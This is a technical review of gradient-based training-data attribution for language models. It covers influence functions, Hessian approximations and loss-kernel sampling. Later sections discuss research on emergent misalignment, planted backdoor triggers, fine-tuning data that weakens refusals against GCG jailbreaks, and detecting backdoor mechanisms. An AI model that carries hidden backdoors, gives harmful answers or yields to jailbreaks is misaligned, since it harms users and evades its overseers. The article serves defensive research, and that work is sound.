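For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by solving for H⁻¹g(q) step by step, using products of the Hessian with a vector. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that one common method of this kind often needs thousands of these products, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient. Researchers therefore often replace the Hessian with something simpler.

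The simplest replacement is the identity matrix, which gives the plain dot product. The next simplest is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss but treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. It has no negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that this matrix equals the Fisher information matrix for the usual language-model loss. One can estimate it by sampling targets from the model's predictions, computing a gradient g for each, and averaging the outer products ggᵀ, which contain the product of every pair of entries in g.

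Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, use the gradients of the actual training examples instead. If G is a matrix with one such gradient per row, the influence becomes

g(q)ᵀ (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

Directions in which many examples have large gradients now count as highly curved, so the formula gives them less weight. The score therefore depends more on what the two inputs have in common that most examples lack.

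Even this matrix is too large for all the weights of a big model. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes two more simplifications. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block, and it builds each block from two small matrices, as *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes. One matrix, A, is the average of aaᵀ over the activations that enter the layer. The other, S, is the average of ssᵀ over the gradients that come back. The corrected gradient for the layer is then, before damping,

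A⁻¹ ∇W S⁻¹

For one token, the layer's contribution to the influence is (aᵀA⁻¹a′) × (sᵀS⁻¹s′). This has the same form as the dot product above, except that A⁻¹ and S⁻¹ give less weight to directions that are common in the data. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. The layer's full block would have 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million.

K-FAC assumes that the size of the activations is unrelated to the size of the returning gradients. If a single weight's activation a and returning gradient s are both 2 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest, a² and s² each average 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 4. The true average of a²s² is 8. EK-FAC corrects this by keeping K-FAC's directions but measuring the average squared gradient along each of them, which gives 8.

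*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that in ReLU networks, the part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton leaves out contains only interactions between layers. K-FAC ignores those interactions anyway, so Gauss–Newton's linear approximation adds no further error for these networks. This doesn't hold for transformers, because their attention and smoother activation functions add curvature within layers.

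A closer approximation doesn't always give better results. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear improvement from EK-FAC over the coarser K-FAC for finding the training examples behind the behaviour of GPT-2-style models.

### Sampling weights instead of inverting a matrix

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by changing the weights many times and recording what happens to the losses. The procedure is:

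1. Start from the trained weights w\*.
2. Take a small step that combines the gradient of the training loss on a random batch, a pull back towards w\* of strength γ, and random noise.
3. Run the model on every example of interest and record each loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times, usually in several separate runs.
5. For each pair of examples, calculate the covariance of their losses across all the samples.

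The gradient and the pull keep the sampled weights close to the trained ones, while the noise varies them. The covariance between two examples' losses across these samples is positive if the losses tend to rise and fall together. The Bayesian influence function is the negative of this covariance. It equals the rate at which one example's average loss over the sampled weights would change if the other example counted for more in training.

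To first order, the covariance is a weighted product of gradients. Let Δ = w − w\*. Each loss is then approximately a constant plus g · Δ, so for examples i and j

covariance ≈ gᵢᵀ Cov(Δ) gⱼ

If the sampled weights follow a normal distribution around w\*, Cov(Δ) is approximately (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the training loss at the scale used for sampling. The covariance with the query is then the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. In the two-weight example with negligible γ, the first weight has a variance of 1/10 and the second has a variance of 1. The covariances with the query are 4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 for A and 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 for B, the same as before.

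The covariance also includes effects that gradients don't capture. If two examples both have the loss w², their gradients at w = 0 are zero, and so is their influence. But if w varies normally around zero with a variance of 1, the covariance of the losses is 2. Using the covariance could help with answers the model already predicts with high confidence, whose gradients are close to zero. However, Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation is invalid for neural networks. The derivation explains what the method is related to but doesn't show that the covariances are accurate.

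The sampling works with any differentiable model and compares individual tokens as easily as whole texts. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". For 400 texts and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, mainly because EK-FAC first has to estimate and invert its matrices. But on a small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the sampling.

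The new method's accuracy varied more. Kreer and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. On the image classifier, the new method did about as well as EK-FAC. On a very small language model that they fine-tuned, its correlation was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain dot product, even after a wide search for its best settings. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling weights well in language models.

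### Do the covariances separate different mechanisms?

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use the same sampling to compare every pair of inputs. The resulting table of covariances is the loss kernel. They prove that if two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, the covariance between an input from one task and an input from the other is zero. In that case, the training loss is a sum of two parts that share no weights, so the sampling changes each set of weights independently. Adam and colleagues point out that real networks rarely divide this cleanly, because one weight often serves several purposes.

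They tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that had perfectly learned addition and division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division problems were concentrated near zero, while many of those within each task were much larger. A map that placed inputs with highly correlated losses close together showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster of divisions with a dividend of zero. The answer to these is always zero, so the model could solve them without dividing, and the method may have found a shortcut within a single task.

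This is encouraging, but Adam and colleagues did not work out the model's circuits, so they could not confirm that addition and division used different ones. The test was also easier than a real case because each task had its own tokens, so the two tasks shared no input embeddings, whatever the later layers did.

In another experiment with a clearer known difference, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, which an image classifier could learn only by memorising them. These images formed a separate cluster, and their losses varied about twice as much as those of other images when the weights changed. This variance alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.958, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It shows that memorised images are unusually sensitive to weight changes, but the cluster is better evidence that they respond alike to those changes.

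Two inputs can have correlated losses because their outputs are similar, even if they share no mechanism. With some settings, noise in the final layer's weights made the losses of all images with the same label rise or fall together. Ten sampling steps recovered the labels perfectly even on an untrained network. Plain gradients have the same problem, so researchers often leave out the final layer's weights. In the maths model, an honest answer of 48 and a copied answer of 48 could look related just because the answers match. A fair test would compare responses that reach the same answer by different routes, and responses that reach different answers by the same route.

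The result also depends on how far the sampling moves from the trained weights. Images of similar colours tended to have correlated losses when the pull back towards those weights was weak, but a stronger pull made the correlations follow categories such as dogs or birds more closely. Two inputs can therefore appear to share a mechanism at one setting and not at another, so a comparison should hold over a range of settings before it is relied on. Adam and colleagues recommend using the correlations to choose which inputs to study, and interventions to find out what the model does with them.

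## Can gradients trace a behaviour to the training data behind it?

Comparing parameter gradients can also link a response to the training examples that taught the model to give it. Suppose only some of the maths model's training problems had contained a leaked answer. If the model then copied a leaked answer, the comparison should identify those problems. But a training example can have a similar gradient because it uses the same skill, contains the same fact, or just looks similar, for instance because both answers are a single letter. Similar appearance alone is little evidence of why the model behaves as it does.

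### Evidence for shared skills

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used gradients to choose training data for a particular skill. They had a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, none of them from the target benchmarks, and a handful of example questions from each benchmark. The method, LESS, has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5 per cent of the pool with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others fixed. Save a copy after each of four passes through this data.
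2. For each example in the pool, compute the update that the Adam optimiser would make to the added weights. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient using running averages from earlier steps, so the update can point in a different direction from the gradient.
3. Compress each update with a random projection.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each update and the average gradient of the example questions, and add up the results over the saved copies.
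5. Train on the 5 per cent of the pool with the highest scores.

Step 4 uses the cosine because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, so a dot product would favour short answers.

The table gives scores for Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), reading-comprehension questions in nine languages (TydiQA) and hard reasoning problems (BBH). BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rarer words more weight. The "hidden states" method compares the model's final-layer activations.

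| Benchmark | Random 5% | BM25 | Hidden states | LESS | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five of them.

Xia and colleagues concluded that gradients identify the kind of reasoning a task requires and not just its surface form. In their main example, the target was a Bengali question about a passage. BM25 and hidden states picked Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English question about a passage. But questions about a passage also tend to share an answer format, a short phrase from the text, so the example doesn't show whether LESS matched the reasoning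 or the format. Xia and colleagues also found that data selected using a model with only 14 million weights, which could not solve the tasks itself, was still useful for training larger models. This suggests that at least part of the signal that identifies useful data is simpler than the skill needed to solve the tasks.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offer stronger evidence. They sampled 5 million documents from the pretraining data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They used EK-FAC influence functions to rank these documents by their effect on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 maths questions. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For maths questions, it almost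 never appeared there, even when it was in the sample.

A document that influenced the model's answer to one maths question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type, even though the numbers were different. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task. For most questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation.

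So the scores reflected more than shared numbers. Similar wording and layout among questions of the same type could explain some of the correlation, but code that computes a slope looks quite different from a worked answer in prose. In a separate fine-tuning test, Ruis and colleagues removed documents according to their influence and retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random or by plain gradient similarity.

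### The same questions in different formats

Most benchmarks have their own answer format, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the skill tested from the effect of the format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the two independently. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science and code, and wrote each set in seven answer formats, which gave 35 datasets. Two formats require a binary judgement (true/false or yes/no), four require a choice among four options and differ in how the options are labelled, and one requires an answer in JSON, a structured data format.

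For each dataset, they computed the gradients of 64 examples. They left out the weights that represent individual tokens at the input and output, so that shared answer words could not directly make two gradients similar. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets, A and B, and corrected for noise:

alignment = average cosine between A and B / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

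For example, if the average cosine is 0.2 within each dataset and 0.08 between them, the alignment is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

The gradients of datasets from different benchmarks had an alignment of about 0.4 when the answers had the same kind of format. The alignment was close to zero when the same questions appeared in different kinds of format, as it was for datasets that shared neither questions nor format. This held in eight models from four families, and from early pretraining through to the finished model. A maths question with options A to D therefore has a gradient more like that of a multiple-choice trivia question than that of a maths question with a JSON answer.

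This is strong evidence against treating plain gradient similarity as a sign of shared skill. However, each comparison averages 4,096 pairs of examples, of which at most 64 can involve the same question, so the average could hide a trace of one particular fact. Kim and colleagues also used gradients without a curvature correction, and such a correction might reduce the effect of a shared answer format.

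Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected. For MMLU, whose answers are letters, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common, and for TydiQA, short answers were 1.9 times as common. Letter answers were still rare in the MMLU selection, rising from 0.9 per cent of the pool to about 3 per cent of the selection. The bigger change was in long answers, which fell from 68 per cent to about 14 per cent.

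Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on data in the right format often raises benchmark scores, so their result challenges only the explanation for LESS's gains. The gradient is a correct guide to the loss here, because training the model to answer with a letter makes letters more likely. But a lower loss doesn't show that the selected examples taught the model the subject.

### Removing a property from the training data

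To check a trace, researchers need to know which examples the model learned from. To establish this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any sentence their filters matched to a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test sentences that the model got right when trained on all the data and wrong when trained on the filtered data. They then tested whether influence scores for those sentences would pick out the training sentences that the filters had removed.

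Each test used a pair of sentences that differed only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main score for a training sentence z was its influence on the correct sentence s⁺ minus its influence on the incorrect one s⁻. If the gradients are not rescaled, this equals

(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻))ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

What the two sentences share contributes about equally to both gradients, so most of it cancels when one gradient is subtracted from the other. Suppose gradients have two entries, one for the general form of the sentence and one for the reflexive, and the curvature is the same in both directions. The correct sentence has the gradient (3, 1) and the incorrect one has (3, −1). A training sentence with a similar form but no reflexive has (2, 0), and one with a reflexive has (0.5, 2). The correct sentence's gradient alone gives these training sentences scores of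 6 and 3.5, so the irrelevant one ranks first. The contrast is (0, 2), which changes the scores to 0 and 4.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three gradient methods: plain gradient similarity (GradSim), K-FAC, and TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from compressed gradients. For each case, the table gives the share of the best gradient method's ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property.

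| Property | Example of a pair | Best gradient method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | K-FAC, 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | K-FAC, at most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | K-FAC, at most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | K-FAC, 30% | 100% |
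| Facts, general text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | TrackStar, 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | TrackStar, 26% | Lower |

GradSim was consistently the weakest method, so correcting for curvature helps. The contrast was essential for reflexives and for words that need a negation. For the other properties, the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking.

A contrast cannot remove the surface difference between its two sentences. For reflexives, that difference is one word, "himself" or "herself", so a word search such as BM25 can find the right sentences perfectly. For facts, a narrow contrast hurts BM25. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris", so a sentence that mentions only France scores as highly as one that mentions both. BM25 did much better on facts without the contrast, so its low scores in the table understate what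 a word search can do.

When a sentence that K-FAC ranked highly lacked the target property, it was often still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. LESS uses this normalisation to avoid favouring short answers, but it can also introduce a length bias.

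Counting every influential sentence that lacks the grammatical pattern under study as an error may be too strict, because a model can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which removing such sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

Facts were especially hard to isolate. For facts well covered by the training text, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. That left 52 usable facts in the general text and 261 in Wikipedia. The low scores for facts may therefore partly reflect how widely the evidence is spread, not just weaknesses in the methods.

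### Tracing a trait instead of one response

The usual influence score starts from the loss on one response, which includes every incidental word in it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a trait instead. They represent the trait as a direction v in the activations of one layer, found for example with a probe, and measure how strongly the response activates it. Apart from its sign, the score for a training example z is

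∇_θ(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where a(x) is the activation on the test input x. The Hessian and the training gradient are the same as before.

Researchers tested the concept-based score on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths mistakes, each mixed half and half with normal examples. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how "evil" its answers were. The concept-based score worked better than the usual loss-based score on all four datasets.

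When asked about revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by learned features to see what a loss-based score and a concept-based score had each picked up. The loss-based score led to features for legal terms, tax relief and, oddly, culinary experiences. The concept-based score led to features for criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which came almost entirely from the misaligned half of the data.

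Both scores took about 20 minutes to compute for 1,000 training examples, not counting the time spent estimating the curvature. Measuring how strongly each training example activates the direction v took only 57 seconds. This shortcut worked well when the training data resembled the harmful answers, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. On a real set of assistant conversations, it was the best method overall. A model trained on the safest 5 per cent of the conversations matched the capability score of a model trained on all of them, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

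A concept-based target requires the investigator to know which trait to look for, so it is useful for explaining a known problem but cannot reveal a mechanism that nobody suspects.

### Finding planted data

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use gradients of activations instead of parameter gradients. Their method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), describes each example by two vectors from one layer: the activation at the last prompt token and the activation gradient at the first response token. The activation summarises the prompt, and the gradient shows how the layer's output would have to change to produce the start of the response. RepT scores two examples by the cosine similarity between their combined vectors.

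To test it, Li and colleagues planted examples in otherwise clean fine-tuning data and used the resulting bad responses as queries. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, as the share of the 100 highest-scoring examples that were planted:

| Planted examples | Random ranking | Best of six other methods | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 250 of 5,000 | 5% | 42.5% (LESS) | 99.6% |
| Backdoor, 250 of 5,000 | 5% | 8.5% (LESS) | 99.9% |
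| Silver has the symbol "Na", 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 39.1% (LoGra) | 93.9% |
| "Korea" in place of "Canada", 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 33.8% (TracIn) | 92.0% |

Using both vectors worked better than using either alone, and averaging over all tokens made the results worse.

RepT's margin over the other gradient methods is large, but the planted data contained words that made it easy to spot. Every backdoor prompt began with "TY", and the false answers about silver contained "Na". An investigator who didn't know the trigger couldn't search for it, but could give the whole failing prompt to BM25, a word-search method. That might find the backdoor examples, because "TY" is rare. None of the six other methods tested was a word search, so the experiment does not show whether RepT finds anything that word matching would miss.

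### Tracing lost safety to harmless-looking data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when none of the training data looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the responsible examples with SimpleLoRIF, which compares compressed gradients from a model's last four layers without correcting for curvature.

They took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code and collected harmful answers the models gave to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by gradient similarity to these answers. The AUROC for telling insecure from secure code was 0.865 in a Mistral model and 0.604 in a Qwen model. For the same models before this fine-tuning, it was 0.431 and 0.552.

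Answer format is unlikely to explain the result, because the two kinds of code look so alike. Familiarity still could, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples, and gradients on familiar data may differ from those on new data for reasons unrelated to harm. Running the same test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help rule this out. The result also depends on the model. When Reddy and colleagues used the Qwen model to compute gradients for the Mistral model's harmful answers, the AUROC was 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

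Their second experiment used Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They scored each example by its similarity to unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the top 20 per cent, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. For comparison, they removed 20 per cent at random, by a language model's safety rating, or with an earlier gradient method from He and colleagues. The table shows how often the GCG attack succeeded against each model, averaged over three training runs. GCG adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

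| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Language model's rating | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Earlier gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SimpleLoRIF | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report a relative reduction of up to 22 per cent. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. SimpleLoRIF also lowered the success of an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, by 3.0 to 6.7 points. Scores on general, coding, maths and medical tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

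Comparing the methods at 20 per cent removal favours SimpleLoRIF over the language model's rating. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rating worked best at 10 per cent removal, which lowered the attack's success rate to 35.0 per cent. SimpleLoRIF's lead is therefore about 5 points when each method uses its best setting, compared with 9 when both remove 20 per cent. Removing 40 per cent with SimpleLoRIF increased the success rate again, to 39.0 per cent.

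Topic and language seem to have affected the scores. SimpleLoRIF removed about 40 per cent of two subsets built around harmful requests, including some examples in which the assistant refused. It also removed English conversations more often than those in other languages, perhaps because the unsafe responses are in English and the scores partly matched language. But topic cannot explain all the differences in what it removed. SimpleLoRIF removed between 8 and 19 per cent of each of three maths subsets, whereas the rating removed about 15 per cent of each. In one of these subsets, Python error messages were more common among the examples SimpleLoRIF removed. Reddy and colleagues stress that such patterns are correlations and may not be what harms safety.

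The surface form of training examples can be part of what causes a behaviour. Reddy and colleagues describe an experiment in which He and colleagues used gradients to select 100 harmless examples similar to harmful ones. Many were lists, bullet points and maths questions. Fine-tuning on the selected examples raised attack success to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random examples.

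### Examples that repeat one another

Filters and selection methods usually score each example separately, although examples can duplicate one another's effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term for the whole group. If training on the group changes the weights by δ, then

change in target loss ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

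where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the target loss. For example, let the loss be ½(1 − w)², with w at 0, and let each of two identical examples raise w by 0.5. Scored separately, each should lower the loss by 0.5, for a total of 1. But the loss is only 0.5 to begin with. For both examples together, δ is 1 and the formula gives −1 + ½ = −0.5, which is correct. The first example lowers the loss by 0.375, and the second adds only 0.125.

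Heo and colleagues choose examples one at a time and use this term to lower the scores of those that repeat examples already selected. For fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, selecting data by the usual influence scores worked worse than selecting it at random, while their method was best on five of seven tasks. A high individual score is therefore poor evidence that a group of similar examples is useful, or that removing the group will have a proportionally large effect.

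### Which comparisons matter

A method for finding the training examples behind a response should beat BM25, whether the BM25 query is the whole response or a contrast. A method for selecting or filtering data should beat both random selection and selection matched only on answer format and length. Kim and colleagues recommend controlling for format, but the main experiments with LESS, RepT and SimpleLoRIF did not include such a comparison. Retraining without the selected examples then tests whether they affected the behaviour, whatever they have in common.

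Tracing has worked best for behaviours that depend on a few distinctive examples, such as planted data. It has been much less reliable for facts, where many loosely related sentences each contribute a little.

The choice of contrast matters for the maths model too. For a copied answer of 48, a good contrast is an honest solution to the same problem, with the same answer and a similar length and layout. Subtracting one gradient from the other then removes most of the effect of the topic, format and number. A wrong answer such as 51 would be a worse contrast, because the difference would include the effect of the number, and the search would favour any training problem whose answer is 48. The copied and honest solutions would still differ in wording, so averaging over many such pairs would be safer.

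## Do gradients detect hidden mechanisms better than activations do?

Two studies compare gradients with activations directly, but their detectors had different information to learn from. Drechsel and Herbold used labelled examples of a concept and found that activations are better for recognising it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used only examples of normal behaviour and found that a method related to parameter gradients is better for noticing that a model has used an unusual mechanism. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict.

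### Recognising a named concept

Drechsel and Herbold built a separate detector for each concept. Each training example is a text that stops just before a word expressing the concept, along with the word that actually follows and an alternative. For gender, the two words might be "she" and "he". For each word, they recorded one of three signals: activation values, activation gradients or parameter gradients. They then subtracted one word's signal from the other's.

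They combined these differences in two ways. The simpler one averages them, with signs chosen so that they all point the same way, for example from "he" to "she". This gives a direction d, and a new example with signal S gets the score

score = d · S / (‖d‖ ‖S‖)

which is the cosine similarity between the two. The alternative is to train a very small network that compresses the signal into one number, z, and predicts the difference from it:

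z = tanh(w · S + b)  and  predicted difference = zv + c

Here z is the detection score, and w, b, v and c are learned parameters. To intervene, they take the direction that either procedure produces and add a multiple of it to the model's activations, or to its weights if the signal was a parameter gradient.

The 15 tasks include gender, emotion, religion, the language of a text, the country a city is in, and looking up a value in a short list. The ten models have 70 million to 9 billion weights.

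The detection score is strict because it is the lowest of up to four numbers. Two are AUROCs, one against neutral text and one against the hardest rival concept. The others are the shares of neutral and rival examples that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. A detector that recognises religious text but confuses Christianity with Islam therefore scores badly. The intervention score is the average of how much the target word's probability rises when the intervention strengthens the concept and how much it falls when the intervention weakens the concept. Drechsel and Herbold allowed only interventions that kept a measure of general language modelling at no less than 99 per cent of its original value.

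The table averages their scores over eight of the tasks and five of the models, for which they also tested a logistic probe (a standard classifier trained on activations). Detection scores are out of 100, and intervention scores are in percentage points of probability.

| Signal | Source of the direction | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values | Average | 94 | 5.5 |
| Activation values | Small network | 74 | 6.2 |
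| Activation values | Logistic probe | 95 | 3.5 |
| Activation values | Sparse autoencoder feature | 81 | 5.4 |
| Activation gradients | Average | 88 | 12.5 |
| Activation gradients | Small network | 82 | 8.9 |
| Parameter gradients | Average | 87 | 14.1 |
| Parameter gradients | Small network | 79 | 11.0 |

Activation values detected hidden mechanisms best, but interventions using gradients had the strongest effects. Gradients also had stronger effects over all ten models and 15 tasks, where averaged activation gradients changed behaviour about twice as much as averaged activation values. Both interventions act on activations, so gradients can help even without changing the weights.

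The difference varies a lot between tasks. On name prompts in Mistral-7B, averaged activation values detected the right name perfectly but moved its probability by only 0.6 points. Averaged activation gradients detected it almost as well and moved its probability by 40.6 points. For gender in the same model, however, activation values had the larger effect, 37.6 points against 25.4. Activation values had their clearest advantage in recognising a text's language, where they scored above 91 in all five models, while averaged gradients scored between 52 and 65, apart from one score of 92.

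A direction can be good for detection but poor for intervention. Suppose an activation has two entries, and replacing "he" with "she" raises the first by 10 and the second by 1, but only the second affects what the model writes next. The average difference is (10, 1), which is easy to detect because of the first entry. Moving the activation one unit in that direction raises the second entry by only about 0.1. The gradient points along (0, 1), so moving one unit along it raises the second entry by 1.

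The advantage of activation gradients also depends on the choice of layer. Drechsel and Herbold used either a single layer or all layers together, whichever detected the concept better, and a single layer was better in 93 per cent of cases. Using all layers instead of the best single layer for detection raised the intervention score of averaged activation values by 2.8 points and lowered that of averaged activation gradients by 7.2, which removed most of the gap between them. Choosing layers for detection therefore put activation values at a disadvantage in the intervention test. Parameter gradients kept their advantage when every method used all layers. All these results concern only the next word, and the effects on longer responses may differ.

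### Before and after the word appears

The activations just before a pronoun don't depend on which pronoun follows, so Drechsel and Herbold added each candidate word to the text and read the activations at that word. But an intervention has to act earlier, while the model is predicting the word. Gradients avoid this mismatch because they can come from the earlier position.

Sparse autoencoder features can help measure how much the position matters. The autoencoder's training doesn't depend on the two candidate words, so researchers can look for a relevant feature at either position. Choosing the feature from activations before the word raised the average intervention score from 5.0 to 7.5 points and lowered detection in all ten models. The score rose by a large amount in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, but did not rise in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 or Mistral-7B.

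A gain of 2.5 points is about a third of the 7-point gap between averaged activation values and averaged activation gradients in the table. The comparison is rough, because it applies a result for autoencoder features to a different method and mixes different sets of models and tasks. Still, it suggests that position accounts for only part of the gap.

Reading activations at the word also makes detection easier, because the detector only has to recognise something already in the text. The gradient methods also receive the word through the loss, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a concept visible in the text is not a hidden mechanism. The probes that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer are closer to the question, and they also worked on activations with labelled examples.

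### Outputs that no trusted example explains

Lyons Keenan and colleagues start from a trusted set of inputs that the model handles by its normal mechanisms. For a new input, they test whether the output depends on the weights in the same way as the outputs for trusted inputs do. If it doesn't, they flag the input. The method requires no examples of the abnormal mechanism and no guess about what it might be.

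The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the model's own output as the target for every input, because nobody has supplied the correct output for new inputs.
2. Make many small changes to the weights, using the sampling procedure of the Bayesian influence function. The gradient steps in this procedure use clean examples kept separate from the trusted set.
3. After each change, record the loss on every trusted and new input.
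4. For each new input, calculate the correlation between its losses and those of each trusted input, then average the correlations. A low average suggests an abnormal mechanism.

They use correlation because the losses on abnormal inputs tend to vary more, which can distort the covariance. For image classifiers, they also tried averaging within each class and keeping the highest average, since a normal picture of a ship only needs to resemble other ships. A third version combines these class averages with a stricter kind of correlation, which falls when two sets of losses differ in mean or spread.

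### The flat-direction argument

The explanation for why this might work starts from the fact that the covariance of two losses is approximately a damped influence function. Let gᵢ and g′ᵢ be the entries of two inputs' parameter gradients along the eigenvectors of the trusted loss's Hessian, which are perpendicular directions with curvatures λᵢ. Then

covariance ≈ sum over directions i of gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

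where β and γ are settings of the sampling procedure. A direction is sharp if its curvature is high and flat if its curvature is low. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should lie mainly in flat directions, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue, while normal behaviour depends mainly on sharp ones. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term in the sum is zero.

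This last step would work equally well without the Hessian, because gradients with no direction in common also have a plain dot product of zero. Curvature matters only when the gradients overlap, and it doesn't always help. Suppose there are two directions with curvatures 10 and 1, β is 1 and γ is negligible. A trusted input has the gradient (3, 1) and an abnormal one has (1, 3). Their plain cosine similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. With curvature, the correlation is

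(3 × 1/10 + 1 × 3) / √(1.9 × 9.1) ≈ 0.79

which makes the abnormal input look more normal. The weighting emphasises the flat direction, where the two gradients happen to agree.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for overlapping gradients that point the same way in every direction they share. Let R be the trusted input's overlap with a normal input divided by its overlap with an abnormal one. Let A be the squared length of the abnormal gradient divided by that of the normal one. The overlaps and squared lengths use the weighting above, after scaling all gradients to the same ordinary length. The normal input has the higher correlation if

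R²A > 1

In the example, suppose a normal input has the same gradient as the trusted one. Then R is 1.9/3.3 ≈ 0.58 and A is 9.1/1.9 ≈ 4.8, so R²A is about 1.6. The normal input does have the higher correlation, 1 compared with 0.79.

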